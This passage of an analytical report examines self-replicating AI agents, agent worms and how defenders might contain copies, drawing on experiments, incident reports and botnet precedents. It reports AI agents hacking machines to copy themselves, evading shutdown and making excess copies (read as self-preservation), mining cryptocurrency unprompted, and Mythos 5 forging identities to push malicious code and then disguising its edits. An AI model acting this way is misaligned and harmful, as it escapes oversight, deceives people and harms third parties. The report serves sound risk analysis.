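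Qwen3.6-27B did better in a separate demonstration on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave it one prompt on the Canadian machine and left it alone. It broke into the American machine and installed a copy, which did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy reached India. Each target had a different weakness. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the researchers said that crossing a border was as easy for the agent as moving between neighbouring machines, but that anyone trying to shut it down would face several legal systems.

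This was one successful run, so we can't tell from it how often such a chain would succeed. If each step worked a third of the time, as it did against the first target, three in a row would work about once in 27 tries. The copies also didn't have to search for their targets, because the researchers had configured every machine so that the name in the prompt led to the next one.

### An adaptive worm on 33 machines

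A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another without human help. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, could exploit only the weaknesses its makers had programmed it to use, so computer owners could stop it by fixing them. In the June preprint *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Nicolas Papernot's group in Toronto and collaborators elsewhere tested a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack on each machine it encounters (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

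The worm ran 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated imitation of a company network. The network had 33 machines, made up of servers, Windows computers and stand-ins for small connected devices. The worm began with no knowledge of the network. On average it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The preprint gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to be the number of machines taken over divided by the number of weaknesses identified.

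The model was an unmodified one from 2025 that runs on a single data-centre GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation. Earlier studies had largely dismissed models of that size as too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues argue that these models reason well enough but know too little, and that a harness can supply the missing knowledge when needed. Their worm read published warnings about three weaknesses that became public only after the model's training had ended, then exploited them. Individual attacks often failed, but the worm still spread because other copies kept returning to the difficult machines until something worked. A modest success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring if attempts use almost no resources and no one interrupts them.

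Most laptops and small devices cannot run a model of this size. When the worm reached such a machine, it installed only its harness, which sent requests to a copy of the model on a machine with a GPU. The 20.4 machines therefore held fewer than 20.4 copies of the model, and many of the infections fall short of self-replication as defined above. This arrangement lets the worm use machines that cannot run the model, but it also makes the worm depend on those that can. If defenders took away every GPU machine, the remaining harnesses would have no model to use.

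The test conditions favoured the worm in other ways. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none ran software to detect or block intruders, and the first model requests went to GPU machines that were outside the network and that the researchers treated as already captured. However, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. They also withheld important details of its design from the preprint.

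Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine. Guan and colleagues had placed their containment outside the machines for this reason. An agent with control of its machine could likewise alter or remove an emergency stop built into a harness.

### Fifteen television boxes

Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm both depended on data-centre GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), published by Anthropic on 12 October, examines whether cheap household devices could replace those GPUs. It concludes that small models "may be months away" from replicating on such hardware, based on experiments that each covered part of the problem.

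One experiment tested whether the hardware could run a useful model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the researchers split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 unbranded Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. At that speed the boxes would need three days to produce 100,000 tokens, which an agent can easily use on one complicated task. Such a copy would presumably also stop working, at least for a time, if somebody unplugged one box.

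In another experiment, Zhou and Freeman had a model with 9 billion parameters set itself up and start running on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight, ranging from small hobbyist boards to Apple computers and data-centre chips, but the process was slow. Volny's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the study, gives setup times of 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for the larger one. Those times fit Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a population of such copies would take days to double.

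The last experiment tested the full sequence but made the break-in trivial. Tom's Hardware describes a network of eight Android devices, emulated on Google's cloud, each with an entry point that required no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, directed an agent that spread from device to device. The agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test could finish the sequence without GLM-5.2 in charge.

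GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, though. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, far too much for the emulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model from Meta. Switching off that one server would have ended the spread. The eight copies of Llama would have kept answering requests, but nothing suggests that Llama could have continued the attack.

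The model that could complete the sequence was too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman found that models small enough to run on cheap hardware, with up to 30 billion parameters, could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when stringing them together and could not complete the sequence. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, the two expect them to match GLM-5.2's current ability by the end of 2026, with small self-replicating models possible soon afterwards. This is an extrapolation, and matching GLM-5.2 would only mean passing a test that left access to the devices open. Anthropic itself cautions that it has not demonstrated an autonomous system spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*.

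Even a very successful spread would yield little computing power. The researchers took Kimwolf, a network of hijacked Android boxes, as a model for scale. Volny reports their estimate that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies, with the combined capacity of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At 15 boxes per copy, that is about two million boxes. Palisade used two H100s to run one copy of Qwen3.5-122B, so the same capacity in a data centre would support about 20 copies of that model. A network of television boxes would be poorly suited to anything that requires fast or difficult thinking, but it would be a nuisance to remove, because the boxes are in private homes and their owners don't know what is running on them.

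### What security experts object to

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, thinks the Palisade targets were too easy to break into. He told The Guardian, in remarks repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, that test environments of this kind are often "like soft jelly" and that the result might be far less frightening at a company with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues largely concede the point. Their paper lists the defences that a real company would have and the targets lacked, and adds that real web applications rarely leave login details for the whole machine where an intruder can find them, as the test applications did. They answer that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that models' ability to break in is improving separately.

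This answer is fair but incomplete. The July attack on Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can get into the production systems of a real technology company. But those agents ran on OpenAI's closed models and were not installing copies of themselves. No experiment described here includes both a defended target and a complete replication.

Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* object that a model is too big to move unnoticed. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Moving them within an hour takes a steady rate of at least 260 megabits a second, which would stand out on an ordinary office network. Air and colleagues agree that the transfer, the sudden load on the GPUs and the network scanning are all visible. But they point out that AI companies routinely move files of this size and start up models, and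 that their agents used several transfer methods, so defenders could not look for one pattern. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant.

The ten-day figure probably exaggerates how hard a self-copying agent would be to detect. It covers all kinds of intruders, including skilled people who take care to stay quiet, whereas an agent that sends 119 gigabytes through a company's network is conspicuous. The argument about legitimate traffic is stronger, since machines with suitable GPUs are mostly found where large models are common. Smaller models also weaken the objection somewhat every year.

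GPU scarcity seems to be the most serious obstacle. Only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have a GPU that could run these models. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers with weaknesses that current open-weight models can exploit, but they did not test this. They expect the bottleneck to ease as capable models shrink and more companies install GPUs. The Toronto worm avoids part of the problem by letting many machines share a few GPUs. Anthropic's television boxes avoid more of it but are drastically slower.

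An agent with money can rent a machine instead of breaking into one, so the objections about soft targets and suspicious traffic don't apply. As early as 2025, RepliBench found models competent at dealing with companies that rent out computing power, although AISI warned that success at such a task does not guarantee success at the whole sequence. An agent that rents has to keep paying, and the hosting company can close its account.

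The evidence is weakest on whether copies can keep running. Air and colleagues ended their chain of copies as soon as the last one worked. Guan and colleagues let their worm run for a week, and they say that surviving copies could retake machines that a defender had cleaned, but their network had no defenders. Pan and colleagues observed agents evading a shutdown when instructed to, but only in the laboratory's test environment. Whether copies would outlast an organised effort to remove them depends on the defenders as much as the model, and experience with botnets (networks of hijacked computers) is a better guide to this than these experiments.

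For now, the experts quoted in Live Science worry more about human attackers than about rogue AI systems. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told The Guardian, according to Futurism, that a rogue AI nobody could shut down is fast approaching. These views are compatible because the agents in these studies nearly always copied themselves on a person's instructions. A criminal could give the same instructions, and the copies would be just as hard to remove as those made by an AI acting on its own.

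### How far open models trail, and what they run on

Palisade's test suggests that open-weight models were three to six months behind Anthropic's. In May 2026, Qwen3.6-27B scored 33 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It was level with GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and far behind Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The comparison favours the open model, though, because Qwen3.6-27B copied its own fairly small set of weights, while the closed models had to install the much larger Qwen3.5-122B.

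Progress within each family has been quick. Claude's success rate rose from 6 per cent with Opus 4 in May 2025 to 81 per cent with Opus 4.6 nine months later. Among the open models, Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, but its successor of the same size did so in 13 per cent of runs. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by roughly this much, one should match Opus 4.6 at the task by late 2026. However, it might be as large as GLM-5.2, which would limit where it could run.

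GLM-5.2's uncompressed weights need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few organisations own that much hardware, and those that do tend to notice unauthorised use. Qwen3.5-122B needs two H100 GPUs, which Air and colleagues price at $5 to $8 an hour. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, an older GPU, at $1 to $2 an hour. It is also small enough for a top consumer graphics card, which can hold models of up to about 40 billion parameters, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

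Renting an A100 for a year costs roughly $9,000 to $18,000. An agent could get this money from its owner, its own earnings or theft. Someone who already has a powerful gaming computer can run the same model at home for little more than the price of electricity.

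## How could an agent end up with nobody in control of it?

An agent that can copy itself usually still has an owner who can stop it, but that control could end in several ways. Somebody might launch an agent and deliberately give up control of it, or neglect one that is still running. An agent might do damage as a side effect of an ordinary task before anybody notices. It might also pursue a goal of its own that conflicts with being stopped. Researchers have documented harmful side effects several times, but the evidence for the other routes is thin.

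### Deliberate launch and neglect

Someone could deliberately launch an agent that nobody controls, even if the model has no fault. Qu, Zhao and colleagues suggest two motives in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026). A developer who makes money from an agent may want it to keep running if any single account is suspended. Others may release an agent as an open-ended experiment, giving it its own money and keeping almost no control over it. Such a release would be hard to trace if it were anonymous. They cite a few partly independent projects, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, but know of no fully independent agent.

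Neglect could leave an agent with nobody in control of it, though the support for this is mostly argument. Qu and colleagues reason that an agent able to pay for itself could carry on after its operator loses interest or disappears, but they cite no case. Owners could plausibly lose track of agents, since OpenAI took nine days in July 2026 to recognise its own. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because an abandoned agent that did no visible harm would rarely be noticed.

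Most abandoned agents on rented servers presumably stop when a payment fails. An abandoned agent becomes a lasting problem if it runs on hardware that nobody switches off, or if it can get the money to pay for its own server.

### Agents that pay their own bills

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can acquire the resources it needs and keep operating without continuing human involvement. They describe four levels of progress toward self-sovereignty.

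| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks using accounts and computing power that a person supplies | Ending the process or cancelling its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs | Closing the machine or account it runs on, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines, moves its keys and memory to them and resumes work | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
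| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also changes its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change | Nothing that a single company or authority could do alone |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its costs:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries)

Inference is the cost of running the model. The next three terms cover outside services, servers and storage, and payment fees. The last term covers failed attempts and can be large. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the work to a professional standard. If failed work earns nothing, each payment at that rate has to cover the cost of 40 attempts. Newer models probably do better, and an agent could take only the few kinds of job it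 does well.

Qu and colleagues take their most concrete earnings figure from a developer who reported on LinkedIn that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention a model that, according to its maker, costs roughly $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a week of continuous work. An agent with those earnings and that cost would roughly break even before other expenses. The earnings are self-reported, and one good week doesn't show that the income would last.

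Always-on agents built with OpenClaw are at Level 1 because they normally run on their owner's machine and use the owner's accounts. Some people use them to trade or do freelance work, but earning money for an owner does not give an agent control over that money.

Truth Terminal might qualify for Level 2. The BBC called it a crypto millionaire in a 2025 headline, and a million dollars would pay to run a chatbot for a very long time. But Qu and colleagues say that most such agents have a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy as a joke or a gamble. A change in one platform's rules could end that income. The income also depends on the novelty of an AI with a wallet, which would wear off if there were thousands of them.

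Spore.fun, a project in which crypto-funded agents reproduce and compete, looks more like Level 3. But its agents share an environment, so whoever runs it could presumably shut them all down. Nothing has reached Level 4. Qu and colleagues find only limited evidence that any agent can support itself for long under realistic conditions, though they expect falling costs to change this.

Once an agent makes copies, control also depends on who holds the money. If all the copies draw on one wallet that the developer can empty, the developer can stop them by cutting off their funds. If each copy has its own wallet, the developer has no power over them and earns nothing from them. Qu and colleagues describe a compromise in which each copy keeps its own wallet but passes part of any surplus to the developer. This seems the most worrying arrangement, because the developer still has a reason to launch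 such agents but can't stop them by withdrawing funds. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear before fully independent copies do.

The levels don't account for theft. The Toronto worm spread through its test network without earning anything, so it had much of the persistence of a Level 3 agent without passing through Level 2. The levels also give little weight to the choice of model. A Level 3 agent that depends on one closed model could lose access to it in an evening, as Fable 5's users did.

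### When an ordinary task goes wrong

The best-documented side effects come from a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran in July 2026, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find hidden data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none.

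In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left accounts and instructions on GitHub that other agents found and used after its run ended.

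These agents had not escaped, because AISI had given them internet access. It had done this, and switched off the developers' misuse filters, to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It had also misconfigured some prompts, which made the task seem impossible without going outside the simulated network. That explains only part of the behaviour, because agents acted the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its targets were real.

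AISI's security staff noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within an hour. As with OpenAI's agents earlier that month, the delay was in noticing the problem.

The behaviour also appeared outside the one faulty test. In September AISI reported that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. The Next Web gave the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

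Anthropic has counted four incidents in its cyber evaluations in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that believes this has no reason to think its attacks will hurt anyone. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and found none as severe, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

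Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes an odder side effect, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. They made some edits under a name that looked the same as an administrator's but contained one Cyrillic letter. Milder unwanted shortcuts are routine. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

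The models identified in these incidents, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are closed, and specialists were running them. Someone with a downloaded model and a badly written prompt could produce the same behaviour and would be much less likely to have a security team watching the traffic.

### Copying that nobody asked for

Some of the Fudan agents copied themselves without explicit instructions. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026), a study at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is mainly about this behavior. In the study, each agent was in charge of an online service that consisted of the agent itself. The service ran on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose management software starts and stops copies of a program on request.

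Zhang and colleagues simulated two kinds of pressure on a service. In the first test, demand rose until the service responded too slowly, and the agent had to restore it to a healthy state. In the second, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. The prompts never mentioned copying. Each model attempted each test ten times.

The researchers tested 18 models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 21 entries. In each test, 18 of the 21 entries copied themselves at least once. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the agents had permission to start more copies and an engineer with an overloaded service would do the same. Requesting another copy from the cluster is also far easier than breaking into a machine and installing one.

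The researchers therefore distinguish the copying a task needs from excess copying. They set the number of copies needed at three and define the overuse rate as the share of attempts in which an agent made more than that. Their risk score averages the overuse rate with a scaled count of all the copies made, then multiplies the result by the share of attempts with any copying. A model that copies itself in every attempt but never makes more than three copies scores close to zero.

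In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both copied themselves in all ten attempts. Claude made 20 copies in total, never exceeded the limit and scored 0.05, while Qwen made 66, exceeded the limit every time and scored 1.00.

Fourteen entries exceeded the limit at least once in the first test, and 11 did in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the agents have a "pronounced tendency" towards uncontrolled replication. That overstates GPT-4o's behaviour in the first test, where it exceeded the limit in one of ten attempts.

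The ranking changed in the second test. Claude Sonnet 4, which had shown restraint in the first, made too many copies in nine out of ten attempts. The prompt had told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available, and the researchers counted the task as complete if the agent moved out of reach of the removal process. Zhang and colleagues interpret the copying as a response to a threat to the agent's survival, but an agent with no wish to survive could do all of this by following its instructions.

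A variation on the first test separates the two explanations a little better. Zhang and colleagues forbade four of the entries to use any of the cluster's resources, then added a warning that failure would lead to shutdown. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine attempts in the original test, two under the ban and three after the warning. The researchers see the increase from two to three as a sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one attempt could easily be chance. The drop from nine to two under the ban is clearer. The researchers also write that the Claude models stopped copying themselves altogether, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in all ten attempts under the ban.

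In this study, 12 of the 15 open-weight entries copied themselves in each test, and the researchers say that this included copying the weights. The closed models copied only their harness and still sent requests to the developer's servers. Every copy stayed in a cluster that the researchers could switch off. Zhang and colleagues mention a real user whose misconfigured agent kept adding copies indefinitely, but they don't say who the user was or how the incident ended.

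AISI reported no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its review of evaluations up to late 2025. This hardly contradicts the Shanghai results, because AISI told models to perform the separate steps of replication, whereas the Shanghai agents had a job that extra copies would help them do. AISI cautions that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model would try to replicate unprompted. It did search more than 2,700 transcripts for spontaneous misbehaviour, but it was looking for models that deliberately underperformed. Its finding is reassuring about behaviour in those tests but is little evidence of what an agent would do under pressure to keep a service running.

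*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an agent model called ROME by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes an agent that diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training. The agent also opened a connection from the company's network to an outside machine. The researchers learned of this from firewall alerts. The agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

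This is probably the best evidence of an agent pursuing something nobody had assigned, in this case a resource that could pay for servers. It is still far from a plan to become independent. The researchers attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning, which can reward useless or harmful habits along with useful ones. ROME was built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, but the incident took place on servers that its developer controlled, so the public weights did not make it harder to stop.

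### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

Some critics think the term "rogue agents" misdescribes these events. After reading the full prompt that AISI published from its July runs, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not intend. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures more important issues.

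One issue is who was at fault. AISI chose to allow internet access and wrote the faulty prompts. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. Blaming a rogue agent could understate the responsibility of the organisation that launched it.

Schneier is right that most of these agents were trying to complete a task someone had given them. But GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions in AISI's worst case violated the site's terms of service. A person who forged identities to get malicious code approved could not excuse it by saying the assignment hadn't forbidden it. The loophole explanation is also not very comforting, since no prompt can list everything an agent should avoid, and most owners will write worse prompts than AISI.

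We can describe an agent's behaviour without settling what lies behind it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that an agent "plans" when its outputs are ones we would associate with planning in a human. The report does not claim that the agent understands or intends anything. In the same sense, Mythos 5 deceived people, whatever it represented internally at the time.

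Prevention depends heavily on the cause. Clearer prompts and better training may reduce side effects, but they won't deter somebody who wants an agent to run without an owner. The cause matters much less to a hosting company that has found a harmful agent on one of its servers. The company has to end the process in any case, and it can do so without knowing whether the owner is a criminal, has died or has forgotten about the agent.

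The cause matters again when the company asks whether the agent will come back. An owner who forgot about the agent will probably help find any other copies, but someone who launched it on purpose can start it again elsewhere from the same downloaded file.

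## What could still stop copies that are already loose?

An agent restarted from a downloaded file still needs a machine, electricity, a network connection and often money, and other people supply nearly all of these. Each of those people can stop some copies, but not all of them. Whether together they can stop the agent altogether depends on how fast they remove copies and how fast the agent makes new ones.

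### Who can cut off what

A company that rents out servers can end an agent's process and close the customer's account within minutes, once it knows which customer is running the agent. Few people have data-centre GPUs at home, so hosting companies are the most useful defenders against agents that need them. If an agent has broken into a machine instead of renting it, the owner can wipe the disk. The owner of an expensive GPU server will want to do this, but the owner of a hijacked television box may never learn that anything is wrong.

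A data-centre operator can cut the power to a rack, and a grid company can cut it to a street, but this is crude because everyone else on the same supply loses power too. Weights on a disk survive a power cut, so the agent may start again when the power returns. An off switch built into the chip would be more precise, but most chips now in use don't have one.

An internet provider can disconnect a customer or block traffic to particular addresses. A disconnected copy may keep running, but it can't earn money, copy itself to machines elsewhere or attack anyone outside the building.

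Banks can freeze accounts, and an agent has trouble opening one because it has no legal identity. Cryptocurrency avoids both obstacles. As Qu and colleagues point out, whoever has a wallet's cryptographic key controls the money in it, and nobody can disable the wallet. But the agent still has to spend the money somewhere. Some services that sell access to models already accept cryptocurrency, and any of them could refuse a payment or ask who is paying. These payment controls don't affect an agent that steals its computing power.

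Sites that host models could withdraw the weights. An agent that would otherwise download a fresh copy, as some of Palisade's did, would then have to send the weights from one machine to the next. Anthropic lists transfers of several gigabytes among the signs that a copy is moving onto a device, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz. But withdrawing a popular model would inconvenience its lawful users, and other sites would probably still have it.

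Police can combine several of these measures. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that US authorities removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers in November and seized domain names that criminals had used with it. Officials can therefore delete unwanted software directly from others' machines, at least when only about a hundred are involved.

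The right measure depends on how the agent gets its computing power. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports three scenarios that Anthropic's researchers imagine: a slow "digital slime mold" that spreads across insecure devices, a model that breaks into data centres at high speed, and one that swindles people out of computing credits. Internet providers could do the most against the slime mold. The owners of GPU servers would have to deal with the break-ins, and the companies that sell computing power would have to deal with the fraud.

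### Removal has to be faster than copying

A population of copies grows only if the agent makes copies faster than defenders remove them. Qu and colleagues write this condition as λ(spawn) > λ(takedown), where each λ can be read as a rate per copy per day. If both rates are constant, a population that starts with *N*₀ copies has this size after *t* days:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ e^([λ(spawn) − λ(takedown)] *t*)

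Let *D* be the number of days the population would take to double if nobody interfered, and *H* the number of days defenders would take to halve it if all copying stopped. Then λ(spawn) = ln 2/*D* and λ(takedown) = ln 2/*H*, so the population shrinks whenever *D* is greater than *H*.

*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) measured how fast people remove the Mirai malware from household devices. Mirai appeared in 2016 and takes over cameras, video recorders and routers, largely by trying default passwords. The researchers worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. They randomly assigned customers with infected devices to be quarantined, emailed or left alone for 14 days as a control group. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved domains and saw a page of advice on cleaning the device. The researchers also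 tracked business customers, whom the provider never notified about such infections.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection | *H* at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 3.8 days |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 6.6 days |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 7.2 days |
| Business customers, no notice | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 11.2 days |

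The last column is calculated from the 14-day results. Under quarantine, 8 per cent of infections remained, so λ(takedown) = −ln(0.08)/14, or about 0.18 a day, and *H* = ln 2/0.18, or about 3.8 days. If an AI agent's copies disappeared at the same rate and never returned, quarantine would contain any agent whose unhindered doubling time is longer than 3.8 days. With no notice, the doubling time would have to be longer than 7.2 days for the agent to be contained.

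Suppose 1,000 copies are loose and would double every five days if left alone. With quarantine, there would be about 290 after 30 days, but about 3,600 if nobody told the owners. If the copies would instead double every two days, quarantine would only slow their growth, and there would be about 146,000 after 30 days.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that early replicators would take days to double, which is close to this boundary. Judging by the setup times, the smaller of their two models might double in less than 3.8 days if it found new devices quickly, but the larger would have little or no time to spare. The estimate applies to devices that can all reach one another, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models May Soon Be Capable of Self-Replication*, and home routers normally prevent that. But setup may get faster. When the smaller model passed notes from one generation to the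 next, its success rate at setup rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent, Centrum.cz reports.

An agent with access to data-centre GPUs could spread much faster. Palisade's agents took an hour or less to copy themselves. If they could keep finding vulnerable machines at that pace, defenders would have to remove half the copies every hour just to keep the number from growing, and internet providers' customer service could not work that fast. A shortage of suitable machines would probably slow such an agent down long before quarantine did.

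### Where the Mirai figures could mislead

The 92 per cent figure represents 37 of 40 customers. With a sample this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 97 per cent, so *H* under quarantine could be anything from 2.7 to 6 days.

The removal rate was not constant either. At a constant rate, an *H* of 3.8 days would mean that half the infections in the quarantine group ended within 92 hours, but half had ended within 26. Most devices were cleaned quickly, and a few took very long. Those few matter disproportionately because each would keep making copies until it was cleaned.

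Growth depends on how long the average copy survives. At the constant rate above, the average copy would survive 5.5 days under quarantine. If the last 8 per cent instead survived for 200 days each, they alone would bring the average to 16 days, and quarantine would contain only agents that take more than 11 days to double. The survivors would also be the hardest copies to remove, which would matter more if copies could pass on whatever had protected them.

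Detection was a bigger problem. The provider learned of infections from a daily list compiled by Shadowserver, a nonprofit security organisation. On a typical day, the list covered about a tenth of the infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues could see by other means. If the provider never heard about the other nine-tenths, quarantining the listed tenth would contain only agents that take more than 6.9 days to double in number, which is barely better than telling nobody.

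The surprisingly good result for customers who received no notice probably wouldn't carry over to an AI agent. Mirai normally runs only in a device's memory, so switching the device off removes it. An agent that had saved its weights and startup instructions to disk could restart by itself when the device was switched back on.

Reinfection is harder to judge. Only 5 per cent of 97 customers in an earlier part of the study were infected again within five months. Yet when the researchers cleaned vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, all but one caught Mirai again within an hour. Çetin and colleagues looked for a satisfactory explanation of the difference but found none. An agent that kept a list of machines it had used might return to them more often.

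Quarantine also costs the provider money and annoys some customers. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk. In the earlier part of the study, 19 per cent said that they couldn't work and 5 per cent threatened to cancel their contracts. Çetin and colleagues expect quarantine to be hard to expand because providers have little incentive to use it. In a related experiment on servers with a security weakness, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019), 87 per cent of quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76 per cent of those who got only an email. So quarantine seems to work in more than one setting, if somebody is willing to pay for it.

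Some differences favour the defenders. Each copy of Anthropic's larger model would run across 15 television boxes. If losing any one box stopped the copy, and boxes disappeared independently at Mirai's quarantine rate, half of all such copies would fail within about six hours. Setup took days, so the copies would die out unless the agent kept spare boxes and could repair itself.

The study also doesn't show how quickly hosting companies would act. About 88 per cent of the Mirai addresses the researchers observed worldwide belonged to home broadband networks, and only 0.2 per cent to hosting networks. An agent that needs data-centre GPUs would mostly run on hosting networks, where Mirai was rarely found.

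### Conficker and Kimwolf

Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008, is the closest precedent for software that keeps running with nobody in control of it. Microsoft had already released a patch for the weakness the worm exploited. An industry group then blocked many of the domain names that infected computers contacted for instructions, which largely prevented the worm's creators from using those computers. But hundreds of thousands of computers were still infected more than six years later, mostly because nobody had cleaned them. Research cited by Çetin and colleagues found no clear effect from national clean-up campaigns.

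This precedent is less frightening than it sounds because, without instructions, the infected computers did little except look for others to infect. But an AI agent carries its instructions with it, so cutting it off from its creator might not change its behaviour at all.

Kimwolf, the botnet that Anthropic used as a model for scale, shows what police can do when there is someone to arrest. It grew out of an older botnet, Aisuru, in October 2025. The Hacker News' *DoJ Disrupts 3 Million-Device IoT Botnets* (2026) reports that it included more than two million Android devices, mostly unbranded televisions and set-top boxes, while American prosecutors say over a million. It spread through residential proxy networks, which route other people's traffic through home connections, so it reached devices that a router would normally protect.

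In January 2026 the security firm Synthient published the weakness this method relies on. *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that this slowed Kimwolf somewhat. In March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized domains and servers that the operators of Kimwolf and three other botnets used to send commands. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices. Nearly two dozen technology companies helped the authorities, including Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and PayPal.

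Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa in May, and he was charged with running the Kimwolf DDoS botnet. According to Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet*, investigators say they linked him to Kimwolf through internet addresses, account details, payments and messages. He had earlier told the journalist Brian Krebs that somebody was impersonating him.

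The seizures came about five months after Kimwolf appeared, which is reasonably fast for an investigation in three countries. In the same time, an agent that doubled every five days would double 30 times, enough to turn one copy into a billion, so it would have run out of vulnerable devices well before the seizures. An agent with no operator would also have no command server to seize and no suspect to trace through payments. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic makes a similar point about its hypothetical replicator, which would have no central point to switch off.

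Seizing the servers did not repair the devices either. Krebs on Security writes that by the time of the March operation, several newer botnets were spreading by Kimwolf's method and competing for the same vulnerable devices.

### What could two million boxes do?

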